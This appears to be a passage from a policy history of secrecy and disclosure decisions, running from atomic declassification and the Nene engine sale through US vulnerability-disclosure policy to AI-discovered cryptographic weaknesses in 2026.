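The committee also gave three reasons to withhold information. Disclosure might endanger American military security, weaken the country's position in international discussions, or damage the government's patent position. The committee expected the weight of each reason to change with the state of knowledge and the international situation. It considered adding "information that cannot be kept secret" to the reasons for release, but decided against it.

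The members disliked secrecy in principle and were not convinced that concealing scientific information could contribute to national security in the long term. They conceded that there were probably good reasons to keep close control of much of it if war was likely within five or ten years, but they believed that such control would weaken the country "disastrously" perhaps twenty years later. Their advice therefore depended on a forecast of war, which physicists and chemists were no better able to make than anyone else.

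Groves told a Senate committee that same autumn that the United States would stay ahead if both sides kept secrets. If America published everything and its rival published nothing, he argued, the rival would eventually learn something the Americans did not know and move ahead. This argument assumes that each country's scientists work about as well in secret as in the open. The members of the declassification committee had spent the war struggling to fill gaps in basic knowledge. John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who helped to run the system, described the committee's work in *Physics Today* in November 1950, and he thought their wartime experience had convinced them that this assumption was wrong.

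The committee sorted the project's information into three classes. The table uses Manley's account of them.

| Class | When to release | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I: basic science with little direct use in making or using nuclear materials | At once | Fluorine chemistry, elementary theory of chain reactions, most medical research |
| II: useful to national welfare and long-term security, but with a direct bearing on production or weapons | At a date that depends on the trend of international events | Nuclear properties of certain isotopes, theory and operation of production units, theories of weapon efficiency |
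| III: of immediate military use, and mostly of little use to science | After a real reduction in the threat of atomic war | Weapon design, stockpiles, production figures |

President Truman and the Secretary of War approved the policy, and Groves had a secret guide to it ready by 30 March 1946. The director of the laboratory concerned first checked that a document was safe to release and would not harm the government's patents, then sent it to a Responsible Reviewer, a scientist in the same field. If both agreed, the declassification officer at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made the final decision. If they disagreed, one of four Senior Responsible Reviewers settled the matter. Manley was the senior reviewer for weapons.

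At first the Army would release only what the guide listed as unclassified. Scientists complained that the guide was supposed to leave room for judgement, and the Army gave way. In August 1946 the four senior reviewers told Groves that nobody could keep "the facts of nature" secret for long, and that trying to do so for even a year or two did the country no good.

By the end of 1946 the system had declassified about 500 documents, which many scientists outside the project dismissed as insignificant, according to OSTI. The following year about 120 reviewers recommended releasing more than 1,000 of about 1,200 documents. The approval rate was high partly because laboratory directors chose what to submit.

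The classes left many cases for the reviewers to settle. Manley gives the example of a nuclear constant that outsiders know to within ten per cent and the project knows to within two. Publishing the better figure might save a rival some work, and its source would show that officials trusted it. A paper's origin could also reveal an American laboratory's interests. Some reviewers thought a volume of collected results was more dangerous than the same results scattered across many journals. Manley replied that an active competitor would collect them anyway, though Gordin's findings about the Smyth Report suggest that having information already collected did save the Soviets some effort.

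In 1950 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed a story, repeated in the handbook chapter, that makes fun of reviewers who took such worries too far. A security officer rebukes a scientist for mentioning a secret constant in public, and the scientist finds the number in the Smyth Report. The officer replies that the report gives it in pounds per square inch, while the scientist used kilograms per square centimetre, and asks, "Why make it easier for the Russians?"

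The Atomic Energy Commission took a similar position in 1953. It was withholding measurements that were essential for designing advanced reactors and that took time and unique facilities to obtain. It was willing to slow American progress somewhat if unfriendly nations had to make the measurements themselves.

### The Nene engine

While American reviewers were working through documents, the British government had to estimate what a rival would learn from a machine. In the spring of 1946 the Soviet Union asked to buy Nene and Derwent jet engines from Rolls-Royce, and the right to manufacture them. Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair* reports that the Soviets coupled their order with a threat that refusal could worsen relations with the West and end Britain's hopes of buying Soviet timber, which it badly needed.

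In July 1946, Clement Attlee's Labour government classed the manufacturing rights for all jet engines as secret and refused to sell them to the Soviets. It held back the licence for the engines themselves for some months on security grounds, then gave way. According to Hansard (1948), the record of British parliamentary debates, the government let Rolls-Royce sell ten Nenes in September 1946 and another 15 in March 1947. The Soviets also bought 30 Derwents.

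According to Smithsonian magazine, the warning came from the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, not the military. Bevin told Attlee that the Soviets might be making copies within three to five years, and exclaimed at one meeting, "How mad we are!" The Air Ministry had earlier reassured Attlee about selling its best aircraft abroad, reporting that Rolls-Royce, which was already working on more powerful engines, was confident of staying several steps ahead of any customer.

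Ministers defended the sale in 1948 on procedural grounds. A junior minister told Parliament that the Nene had moved to the "Open" list "in the normal way" and that refusing a licence would have gone against the export policy of the time (Hansard, 1948). Once an engine was on the list, its characteristics and performance could be published, but its drawings and manufacturing data normally stayed secret. Companies still could not export a listed engine to any buyer they chose, so officials had to decide what this buyer would gain.

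The Soviet Union gained a great deal from buying the Nene. By July 1948 it had a prototype of the MiG-15 fighter that used the engine, according to A. R. W. Low, a Conservative minister (Hansard, 1953). By October 1949 the aircraft had reached fighter squadrons, and Soviet factories were mass-producing an almost exact copy of the engine. Even Bevin's estimate had been too hopeful. MiG-15s fought British and American forces in Korea, and when the British examined parts from captured engines they found copies of the Nene, some with more thrust, according to the Air Ministry's junior minister (Hansard, 1951).

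In 1953 the two parties argued about how much of this the sale had caused. Low said that Britain's lead of about five years in this type of engine had shrunk to three or less by 1949. His senior minister, Duncan Sandys, said that the sale had cut the lead by about two years (Hansard, 1953). If that figure is right, Soviet squadrons would have got such an engine in late 1951 without the sale, more than a year into the Korean War.

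George Wigg, a Labour member, replied that the Soviets had captured German jet prototypes and might have developed those. He added that the Nene was obsolete in 1946 and that, according to engineers he had consulted, nobody could get the know-how from the engine itself. The captured parts count heavily against his claim about know-how, but his argument about the German prototypes is harder to dismiss. Low answered that the Soviets had an airframe ready for a fast engine and would not have chosen the Nene if they had had a better one. But in 1954 they displayed bombers with powerful engines of a different type, axial-flow, which Smithsonian magazine says they had developed without British or American engines. The sale probably brought forward an advance that the Soviets would have made later. Everyone who gave a figure in 1953 was attacking the previous government, so two years is a rough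 estimate at best.

The Soviets had also been copying American B-29 bombers that had landed in Siberia in 1944. Smithsonian magazine treats this as a warning Britain should have heeded. But the copying took about three years, so the finished aircraft came after the first Nene licence.

### Know-how and lead time

Thirty years later, by contrast, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) concluded that taking a product apart is "rarely" an effective way to discover current design and manufacturing methods. The report, usually called the Bucy report after J. Fred Bucy, who chaired the Pentagon task force, based its conclusion on four studies, of airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductor devices.

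The task force ranked 17 ways companies pass technology to other countries by how effective they were. The most effective were building a factory and handing it over ready to run, licensing with extensive teaching, and joint ventures. Commercial literature and trade exhibits ranked last, slightly below selling products without maintenance and operating data. Buyers learned more when sellers taught them more actively. The task force admitted that the ranking was "obviously arbitrary", although the four groups had largely agreed on it.

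The task force therefore wanted officials to concentrate on three kinds of export: detailed instructions for design and manufacture, "keystone" equipment (the special machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line), and products that came with sophisticated operating or maintenance know-how. Most other commercial sales could go through quickly. The Commerce Department was receiving more than 200 licence requests a day, and the task force complained that the department spent most of its effort on product sales, the least dangerous cases.

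The Bucy report made an exception for products of direct military significance, so the Nene sale doesn't contradict it, even though the British withheld the manufacturing rights and the Soviets copied the engine anyway. The task force told officials to judge a product by what it could do, whatever use the buyer promised, and a fighter engine would have failed that test. It also noted that the know-how in a product is as old as its design. But an engine that Rolls-Royce regarded as old was new to the Soviet Union, and a five-year-old method can still be a large gain to a country that is further behind.

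The task force believed that lead time shrinks very quickly. When two countries are improving the same technology in small steps, the gap between them narrows whatever the exporter does, because the leader has to work out each improvement for itself while the country behind also learns from what becomes generally known. In such cases, officials should compare what a buyer would gain immediately from a sale with what it would soon achieve alone, and allow the sale when little of the gap remains. If they allow it too early, the buyer can gain as much as it would from a breakthrough.

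The task force used the term "revolutionary advance" for a jump based on a new concept. Such an advance is easier to protect because few people understand it at first, and those people know it is valuable. The task force would have refused to export any key part of one to Communist countries. It also wanted the United States to keep up its own research, because a country that stops advancing soon loses its lead, however strict its controls.

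Most members of the task force and its four study groups worked for large manufacturers, and their conclusions suited their employers, since companies generally want to sell their products freely and keep their methods from competitors. The advice may still be right, but it rested mainly on the members' own experience, and the report contains no study of what Soviet engineers had managed to copy.

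An estimate also depends on which adversary officials have in mind. American enrichment secrets would have helped the Soviet Union little, since it had long ago mastered uranium enrichment, but the United States kept many of them classified because they would have helped countries that had no bomb. The handbook chapter reports a claim that secrecy and other measures against the spread of nuclear weapons delayed enrichment programmes in Brazil and South Africa, giving opponents of the bomb there time to gain power and end the programmes. A delay of a few years matters more when a country's politics may change in that time.

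### What others can supply

Withholding a technology achieves little if the adversary can buy an equivalent elsewhere. Officials call such access foreign availability, and American rules on satellite images later used a version of the concept. The United States and its allies tried to reduce the problem through CoCom, their committee on exports to Communist countries. By the 1970s its members were Japan and all the NATO countries except Iceland. CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and dual-use goods, and the dual-use list accounted for most of its work, according to Wallerstein.

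CoCom was an informal arrangement with no power to enforce its decisions, which each government carried out under its own laws. The Bucy task force found that some members could legally control products but not technical data, which concerned the task force most. It also found that technology had reached Communist countries through agreed exceptions, loose readings of the lists and perhaps deliberate violations. The task force still wanted to keep CoCom because it was the only agreement of its kind. It proposed that the United States stop sharing its know-how in a technology with any member that failed to control that technology.

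In 1979 Congress took up the task force's emphasis on know-how and told the Pentagon to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies. By 1982 the list was about 700 pages long and partly classified, so some exporters could not read the rules that applied to them.

The case for control kept weakening as technology became available abroad. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported on a 1987 draft study by a National Academy of Sciences committee under Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff. The committee concluded that strict controls could benefit American security only where the United States alone had the technology, and that such cases were becoming rarer. The government had a process for lifting controls on goods that the Soviets could already get, but the process had no deadline. Steve Gould, a consultant to the committee, said in *NAS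 Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls* that the Defense Department "has really sat on that process".

### Basic research

By the early 1980s officials were applying export rules to scientific conferences as well as factories. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences whether this was necessary. A panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, answered in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The panel's 19 members included a former director of the National Security Agency, a former Under Secretary of Defense and six current or former university presidents, according to an article in *Physics Today*.

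The panel found that the Soviet Union had acquired a substantial amount of American technology, much of it directly relevant to weapons, but that very little of it had come from universities and open publication. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all four of these conditions:

- The technology is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
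- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it is dual use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source of information about it, or the other possible sources are friendly nations with equally secure controls.

The four conditions combine the Bucy report's concern with production methods and a test of whether the technology is available abroad. They also exclude benefits an adversary would gain only in the distant future, much as the Smyth rules allowed the release of anything others could find within a year. A technology has to meet all four conditions, so doubt about any one of them keeps the research open.

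That left only a "gray area" of research that met the conditions but did not warrant classification, such as campus work on integrated circuits that merged into manufacturing. For this research, the panel proposed letting the government bar citizens of certain countries from working on projects it funded. It also proposed that researchers send some manuscripts to the funding agency when they sent them to the publisher. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes but could not order them. For the rest, the panel preferred "security by accomplishment", or protecting the country by staying ahead.

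President Reagan's directive of September 1985, NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, was simpler than the panel's scheme because it relied on classification. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. This excludes industrial development, design and production, whose results companies and governments usually keep to themselves. An agency must consider whether to classify fundamental research before funding it, and review its grants periodically afterwards.

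The directive thus had no equivalent of the panel's gray area, except that it kept any restrictions in existing statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the wording and a covering memorandum left the administration a loophole. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, in *Physics Today*, welcomed the directive as a milestone but noted that its value would depend on how officials applied it.

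### The artificial star

In the same year, two French astronomers published the idea of the laser guide star, which the American military was keeping secret. Turbulence in the air blurs a telescope's view. Adaptive optics corrects the blur by measuring the distortion in the light of a bright star and bending a mirror many times a second to cancel it. Few objects that astronomers want to study have a bright enough star close by. A laser can make an artificial one by lighting up air molecules several kilometres overhead or a layer of sodium atoms about 90 kilometres up.

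The Pentagon wanted laser guide stars for photographing satellites from the ground and aiming laser weapons through the atmosphere. Will Happer, a Princeton physicist who advised it, proposed the sodium version in 1982. Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie, who knew nothing of this, proposed using them for astronomy in *Astronomy and Astrophysics* in 1985. In 1987 Laird Thompson and Chester Gardner of the University of Illinois reported in *Nature* that they had made one above Mauna Kea in Hawaii. The US government did not declassify its own work until 1991.

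Secrecy therefore kept the sodium idea out of the open literature for about three years, but it lasted for about nine. By 1985 the principle met the Tolman Committee's seventh reason for release, since people outside the programme already knew it. The military still had a reason to withhold its test results, because they would have shown a rival that the method worked and how well, which a published proposal does not show. That reason became weaker once astronomers had made a guide star themselves in 1987. Meanwhile, American astronomers had to work out for themselves what military researchers had already built.

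Outsiders have also independently reached ideas that others developed in secret, as they did with public-key cryptography after GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had invented it. Agencies that keep software flaws secret for their own use are similarly unsure how soon somebody else will find them.

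## Weighing the benefits of release against the security risk

A release that helps a rival usually also helps the country's own industry, scientists and public, so officials need a rule for weighing the rival's gain against the benefits at home. American rules have differed on how sure an official must be before releasing something and on who may review the decision.

### Four American tests

The Atomic Energy Commission stated the comparison most simply in January 1950, when it said that whether an item was secret depended on the balance between its value to hostile interests and the value the United States could expect from spreading it. Quist, who reprints this text and the later ones, shows that the idea was already familiar, since the Tolman Committee had based its three classes on a similar comparison. But the formula did not help officials who had only rough guesses of both values.

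In December 1964 the Pentagon responded to that difficulty by setting a very high threshold. "In certain circumstances", officials could weigh the benefits to other agencies or companies if the information were unclassified against the military or technological advantage of keeping it secret. If they found a net advantage to the United States "beyond a reasonable doubt", the Secretary of Defense, but no one lower, could release it. An official who was only fairly sure that release would do more good than harm had to keep the information secret.

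In October 1970, the Secretary of Defense required officials to weigh the benefits of release against the security risk in every classification decision. D. O. Cooke, a Pentagon official, told a House subcommittee in June 1971 that officials had previously considered mostly what a potential enemy might gain. Under the new policy, they also had to consider what the government, industry, the public and allies would gain from open circulation. The policy covered far more decisions than the 1964 directive, but it did not say how certain officials had to be, so they could comply just by considering both sides.

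President Carter's Executive Order 12065 of 1978 introduced the public interest as a consideration. The order kept the presumption that information which still met the requirements for secrecy should stay secret, but where the public interest in disclosure might outweigh the need for protection, a senior official had to decide whether it did.

With this test in place, people who sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act could ask a judge whether the official had properly weighed the benefits of release against the security risk. Government lawyers complained that judges had begun to second-guess officials on whether disclosure would damage national security, a subject on which the judges admitted they were not experts. President Reagan therefore dropped the test in Executive Order 12356 of 1982. Steven Garfinkel, who directed the office that oversaw classification, said that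 the change was meant to avoid trouble in litigation and that officials still had discretion to consider competing interests. President Clinton restored the test for exceptional cases in 1995, with a provision that it gave nobody a right enforceable in court.

Officials still compare risks and benefits, but almost nobody outside the government can make them show they did it well. As the government argued, judges lack expertise in weapons and intelligence, but they also lack it in medicine and engineering, where they rule on disputes every day with the help of expert witnesses.

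The official comparison is also lopsided. The handbook chapter *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* follows a Supreme Court ruling that national security means the nation's safety, not its general welfare. Harm to general welfare therefore does not count as a risk of disclosure, although commercial and scientific gains count as benefits.

### Borrowing standards of proof

Quist thought officials needed guidance on how sure to be, and looked for it in the law, where judges and juries have weighed doubtful evidence for centuries. In most American civil cases, a party wins by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that its claim is more probable than not. Some civil claims, such as those where deception is a special danger, require clear and convincing evidence. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt because society would rather let some guilty people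 go than jail an innocent one. In general, the law requires stronger proof when a particular mistake would do more harm.

Quist proposed five rules for classification based on the same principle. The last column shows where particular information would plausibly fall, though only the first case is based on one of Quist's own examples.

| Information | Rule | A case that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Crucial to national security | Keep it secret unless it is certain beyond a reasonable doubt that release would not help an adversary | The identity of a secret foreign source |
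| Very important | Release it if the benefits outweigh the risks beyond a reasonable doubt | The design of a warhead for hardened targets |
| Very important, with major commercial or scientific uses | Release it if the benefits clearly outweigh the risks | A new gas centrifuge for reactor fuel |
| Important | Keep it secret if the risks outweigh the benefits at all | Test results from a military laser guide star |
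| Important, and of major significance to public debate | Keep it secret only if the risks clearly outweigh the benefits | The number of software flaws that an agency is hiding |

The first rule gives the benefits no weight. The second and third allow a comparison but presume secrecy, so whoever wants release has to make the case. Under the last two, the official who wants to classify has to make it. Quist expected most information that officials consider for classification to come under the fourth rule. He also suggested that the rules might tighten in wartime, or when officials know a rival's progress from indirect intelligence rather than from its published papers.

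Quist also proposed that when the benefits and risks of release are equal, things should stay as they are, with nuclear information remaining secret and most other information open. If officials cannot tell whether an adversary already has the information, he thought they should presume that it does not, since the owner of a trade secret likewise does not have to prove that no competitor has found it. He would also ignore any damage from release that is smaller than the cost of secrecy, such as storing documents and clearing staff to read them.

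Borrowing standards of proof from the courts has limits. A trial concerns a past event, and each side has a lawyer to attack the other's evidence. An official deciding on classification is forecasting, often alone, with nobody arguing for release. Standards of proof also do not determine how much a company's sales are worth against a soldier's safety. Quist considered giving security risks extra weight but left the question open. The presumption that an adversary lacks the information is the weakest part of the scheme because it becomes less likely to be true each year.

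### How American agencies decide about a software flaw

Software flaws make the comparison unusually direct. An intelligence agency that finds a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the program's maker, in a common program can use it to break into a foreign government's computers. If the agency tells the maker, the maker can fix the flaw, which protects hospitals and banks at home but stops the agency from using it. Since 2010 the United States has had a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies with different interests, or equities, debate whether to disclose such flaws.

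The process hardly operated in its first years. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, said that until 2013 only the National Security Agency (NSA) was reviewing flaws, and only internally, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The public learned of the process in 2014, when researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects web traffic. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known of Heartbleed for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and revealed the process to show that the government leaned towards disclosure. A lawsuit led to the release of the first charter in 2016, and the White House published a new one in November 2017.

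Under the 2017 charter, the review board has members from ten bodies. They are the Departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the Central Intelligence Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department, also runs the secretariat. The National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, oversees the whole. The board weighs four groups of considerations:

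- **Defence.** How widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm an attacker could do with it, and whether enough users would install a fix to outweigh the help that disclosure gives attackers.
- **Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations.** How valuable the flaw is, whether the agencies have another way to get the same result, and whether disclosure would expose their methods.
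- **Commerce.** What would happen to the government's relations with industry if its knowledge of the flaw came out.
- **Foreign relations.** What would happen to its relations with other countries.

An agency that finds a flaw sends the secretariat a description and a recommendation. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which have five to declare an interest. The board's members try to agree, and decide by majority vote if they cannot. An agency that loses can contest the decision within five business days and appeal to the National Security Council's committees. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw should tell the maker within seven business days. If the board chooses secrecy, it reviews the flaw every year, or immediately if it learns that criminals or foreign states are using it. The board can also tell only selected organisations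 about a flaw, or restrict how the government may use it.

In Quist's terms, the charter sets a presumption of release. Agencies should disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. Its premise is that disclosure will serve the national interest in the vast majority of cases. This presumption is close to the last of Quist's five rules, except that several agencies apply it together, including some whose interests secrecy would harm.

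Some flaws never reach the board because an agency bought them from a seller who insisted on confidentiality, often in order to sell them to other customers as well, or received them from a foreign government under an agreement. The agency must report the exclusion to the board's chair, but the other members do not vote on it. McDonald, a security researcher, says the foreign exception exists because allies might stop sharing flaws if they feared that Washington would publish them. He also sees this exception as a loophole that lets agencies avoid the review.

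Officials have long said that they disclose more than 90 per cent of the flaws that go through the process. The only official annual count made public is ODNI's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which reports 39 disclosures for fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were flaws new to the board that year, and the other ten were flaws it had earlier decided to keep secret. The intelligence agencies do not record how many of the 39 the makers fixed.

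If the 90 per cent figure held for that year's new cases, the board kept no more than three of them. But the page gives neither the number the board kept nor the number that agencies excluded, so the claim remains unproved. The ten reversals show that the government had been holding at least ten flaws from earlier years. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the page, told Zero Day that the public does not know how often the agencies that exploit flaws outvote those that defend against them.

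Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that the board can estimate the risk. She notes that Microsoft itself has trouble finding out how many medical devices and banking machines contain a given piece of its code. Jason Healey of Columbia University worries that the presumption in favor of disclosure could be reversed. No statute sets the terms of the process, apart from its reports to Congress, so a president could make agencies justify disclosure instead of secrecy.

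Britain gives more of the work to one agency, GCHQ, which described its equities process in November 2018. As in the United States, the default is to disclose a flaw, and officials review any decision to keep one secret at least once a year. They consider whether anyone could fix the flaw, how much the agencies need it and how dangerous it is to leave it open. A panel of technical experts looks at each case first, and a board takes the cases on which they disagree. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the defensive part of GCHQ, is mainly responsible for the system and can refer a hard case upwards, ultimately to the Foreign Secretary.

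The British arrangement gives defenders more influence inside the agency, and a senior judge oversees it from outside as commissioner. But departments such as health, whose computers would be at risk from a hidden flaw, have no standing vote, unlike Commerce and the Treasury in Washington. Both countries rely on officials to represent the public's interests in these decisions.

### How long a flaw stays secret

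The board has to judge how likely others are to find the flaw. In 2017 RAND published a study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of about 200 zero-days from a private group, some of which had gone to the US government. They estimated that outsiders would discover and disclose about 5.7 per cent of such a collection in a year. The flaws typically lasted about seven years before someone reported them or the maker removed them, sometimes by accident in a new version.

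Also in 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found a much higher rate. They examined more than 4,000 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and a widely used encryption library. Between 15 and 20 per cent of the flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

If the yearly chance of rediscovery, *r*, stays constant, the chance that somebody else will find the flaw within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*. At RAND's rate, the chance that nobody else finds it in a given year is 0.943, so the chance that it is still secret after three years is 0.943³, or about 0.84.

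| Yearly rate | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 6% | 16% | 34% |
| 15% | 15% | 39% | 68% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 79% |

At the low discovery rate, an agency can be reasonably confident that nobody else will find a given flaw within three years, while at the high rate the chance is about even. The risk also grows with the number of flaws the agency holds. Even at the low rate, an agency holding ten flaws has a 44 per cent chance that somebody else will find at least one within a year, assuming that the discoveries are independent.

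The two rates differ partly because the studies counted different things. RAND's figure depends on flaws becoming public, so it misses any rival who finds a flaw and quietly uses it. Herr and his colleagues looked at popular products that many people were searching for flaws, often for a reward, and the rate for obscure software is probably lower. Neither study observed a foreign intelligence service at work, which is what the board most wants to know about.

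Both studies also date from before AI systems could search for flaws on a large scale. In 2026 Mozilla used Anthropic's models to look for old flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed 271 bugs in a single release, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). New CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known flaws, rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google research described in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Part of the year's growth comes from better record-keeping and more software to examine, but AI searching is the main cause.

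Public entries can double without the rediscovery rate doubling. If the rate had doubled, the chance that somebody else knows of a flaw after three years would be 30 per cent on RAND's figures and between 66 and 78 per cent on the others. The Firefox result matters more than the totals, because flaws that had stayed hidden for years were the ones an agency could expect to keep. Any agency relying on one of those 271 bugs lost it as users updated their browsers.

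Searching for flaws with AI also makes disclosure riskier. Hackers attacked customers of the software company BeyondTrust within four days of the announcement of a flaw found by an AI agent. Google's researchers suspect that attackers are using AI to turn such announcements into working attacks. The overall effect looks modest so far. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI (1.3 per cent), about the same share as for other flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. But that figure measures how often attackers use a flaw after it becomes public, and an agency deciding whether to keep a flaw secret needs to know who else might find it first.

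Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argues that AI will find so many flaws that the decision process he once helped to run must change. Its seven-day discussion among ten bodies suits a few dozen cases a year. Makers also have a backlog, which a federal clearinghouse is meant to reduce, but Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts think the government has promised too much.

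### EternalBlue

Secrets can be lost in ways other than rediscovery, and the best-known failure was a theft or a leak. According to press reports, the NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for about five years, along with EternalBlue, a tool for exploiting it. At RAND's rate, the chance that somebody else would find a given flaw in that time is about one in four. An official relying on that figure might well have kept the flaw secret.

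In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing top-secret NSA tools. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) connects the leak to demands for more openness about the government's process for using and disclosing vulnerabilities. The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. The group published EternalBlue a month later. In May a program named WannaCry used it to spread across about 150 countries, locking the files on more than 200,000 computers and demanding payment to release them. British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. In June another program, NotPetya, used EternalBlue to spread from Ukraine and cost companies around the world billions of dollars. The American government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and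 Russia for NotPetya.

Microsoft had released the fix two months before WannaCry struck, but the victims had not installed it. This supports telling Microsoft much sooner, since most users would have had years to update, though disclosure protects only those who act on it. McDonald thinks the board would never have disclosed the flaws behind WannaCry because they were too useful for spying. He cites no internal record, but the 2017 charter would not have prevented the board from keeping them secret.

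Others may rediscover each flaw in a collection separately, but a single theft can also expose them all at once. An agency that counts only the chances of rediscovery will keep too many flaws secret.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In 2026 AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography itself, which protects messages and payments by relying on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. A weakness in the mathematics affects every product built on it, and no maker can send out a simple fix. Users have to move to a different method, which takes large organisations years. Post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to resist future quantum computers, already provide replacements based on different problems.

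The US government heard first, because since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

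The NSA then told Britain's National Cyber Security Centre through classified channels, as Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports. The public found out in stages:

- **30 November:** Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of some of the new post-quantum standards. This was separate work, and it had no practical effect on systems in use.
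- **2 December:** The NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", yet the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new standards at once.
- **3 December:** Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's technology chief, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and declined to name the algorithms.
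- **5 December:** OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement saying that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

The companies and governments did not disclose which algorithms were weak, or how and exactly when the models had found the weaknesses. In the statement on OpenAI's website, the two companies say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They also defend the testing, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Their defense is hard to reconcile with the government's request for a pause.

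Anthropic treated its lattice result differently. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the company showed the work to outside cryptographers and the government, then published it for others to check. The difference makes sense when the risks of publishing are weighed against the benefits. Publishing an impractical attack on a new standard lets experts test the standard before everyone depends on it. If banks already use a system, however, publishing a real weakness in it would help attackers long before the banks could replace it.

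Secrecy also caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security specialists could not judge how serious the danger was, and that the price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Operators could not tell which systems to replace first. The NSA's guidance told them to remove several common methods that the agency does not approve for government use, but did not state whether the discoveries affected any of those methods. The announcement also gave rivals the valuable information that AI can find such weaknesses.

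The NSA also had a conflict of interest, since it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and it knew of the discoveries for months before the public did. Its call to replace the old methods faster counts against the suspicion that it wanted to keep the weaknesses for its own use. But anyone who learns to break the old methods will still be able to read messages that spies recorded while those methods were in use, and the NSA itself warned that adversaries are collecting such messages now. The public does not know whether the equities board ever considered the weaknesses. The board's process was built for flaws that the government finds or obtains itself, and these came from companies.

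The secret has to last until the vulnerable systems are gone. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Under an order that President Trump signed in June 2026, federal agencies have until 2030 or 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. Britain has kept its 2030 date for its highest-priority systems. Even at RAND's rate for software flaws, a secret has about a one in five chance of coming out within four years. That rate is probably far too low here, because two companies with similar models independently found weaknesses within a few months of each other.

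## Estimating harm to society before deployment

Comparing security risks with benefits leaves out the harm that a technology does to society in ordinary use. Since the 1950s, American officials have tried several times to estimate that harm while they could still change or stop the technology. An early attempt, for nuclear power, grew out of a dispute over insurance.

### Nuclear power and the worst accident

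The private companies that Congress had let into nuclear power in 1954 feared that one accident could bankrupt them. Insurers formed pools to share the risk, and by 1956 they offered about $60 million of cover for each plant, when no other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million. The power companies still wanted more. Consolidated Edison, which supplied New York, said it would build its reactor but would not load the fuel until somebody solved the insurance problem.

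Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission proposed that the government cover all damage beyond the private insurance, without a ceiling, because nobody could calculate a realistic one. Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, doubted that Congress would accept unlimited liability. He chose a ceiling of $500 million, which his staff director, James Ramey, had suggested because it was halfway between zero and a billion.

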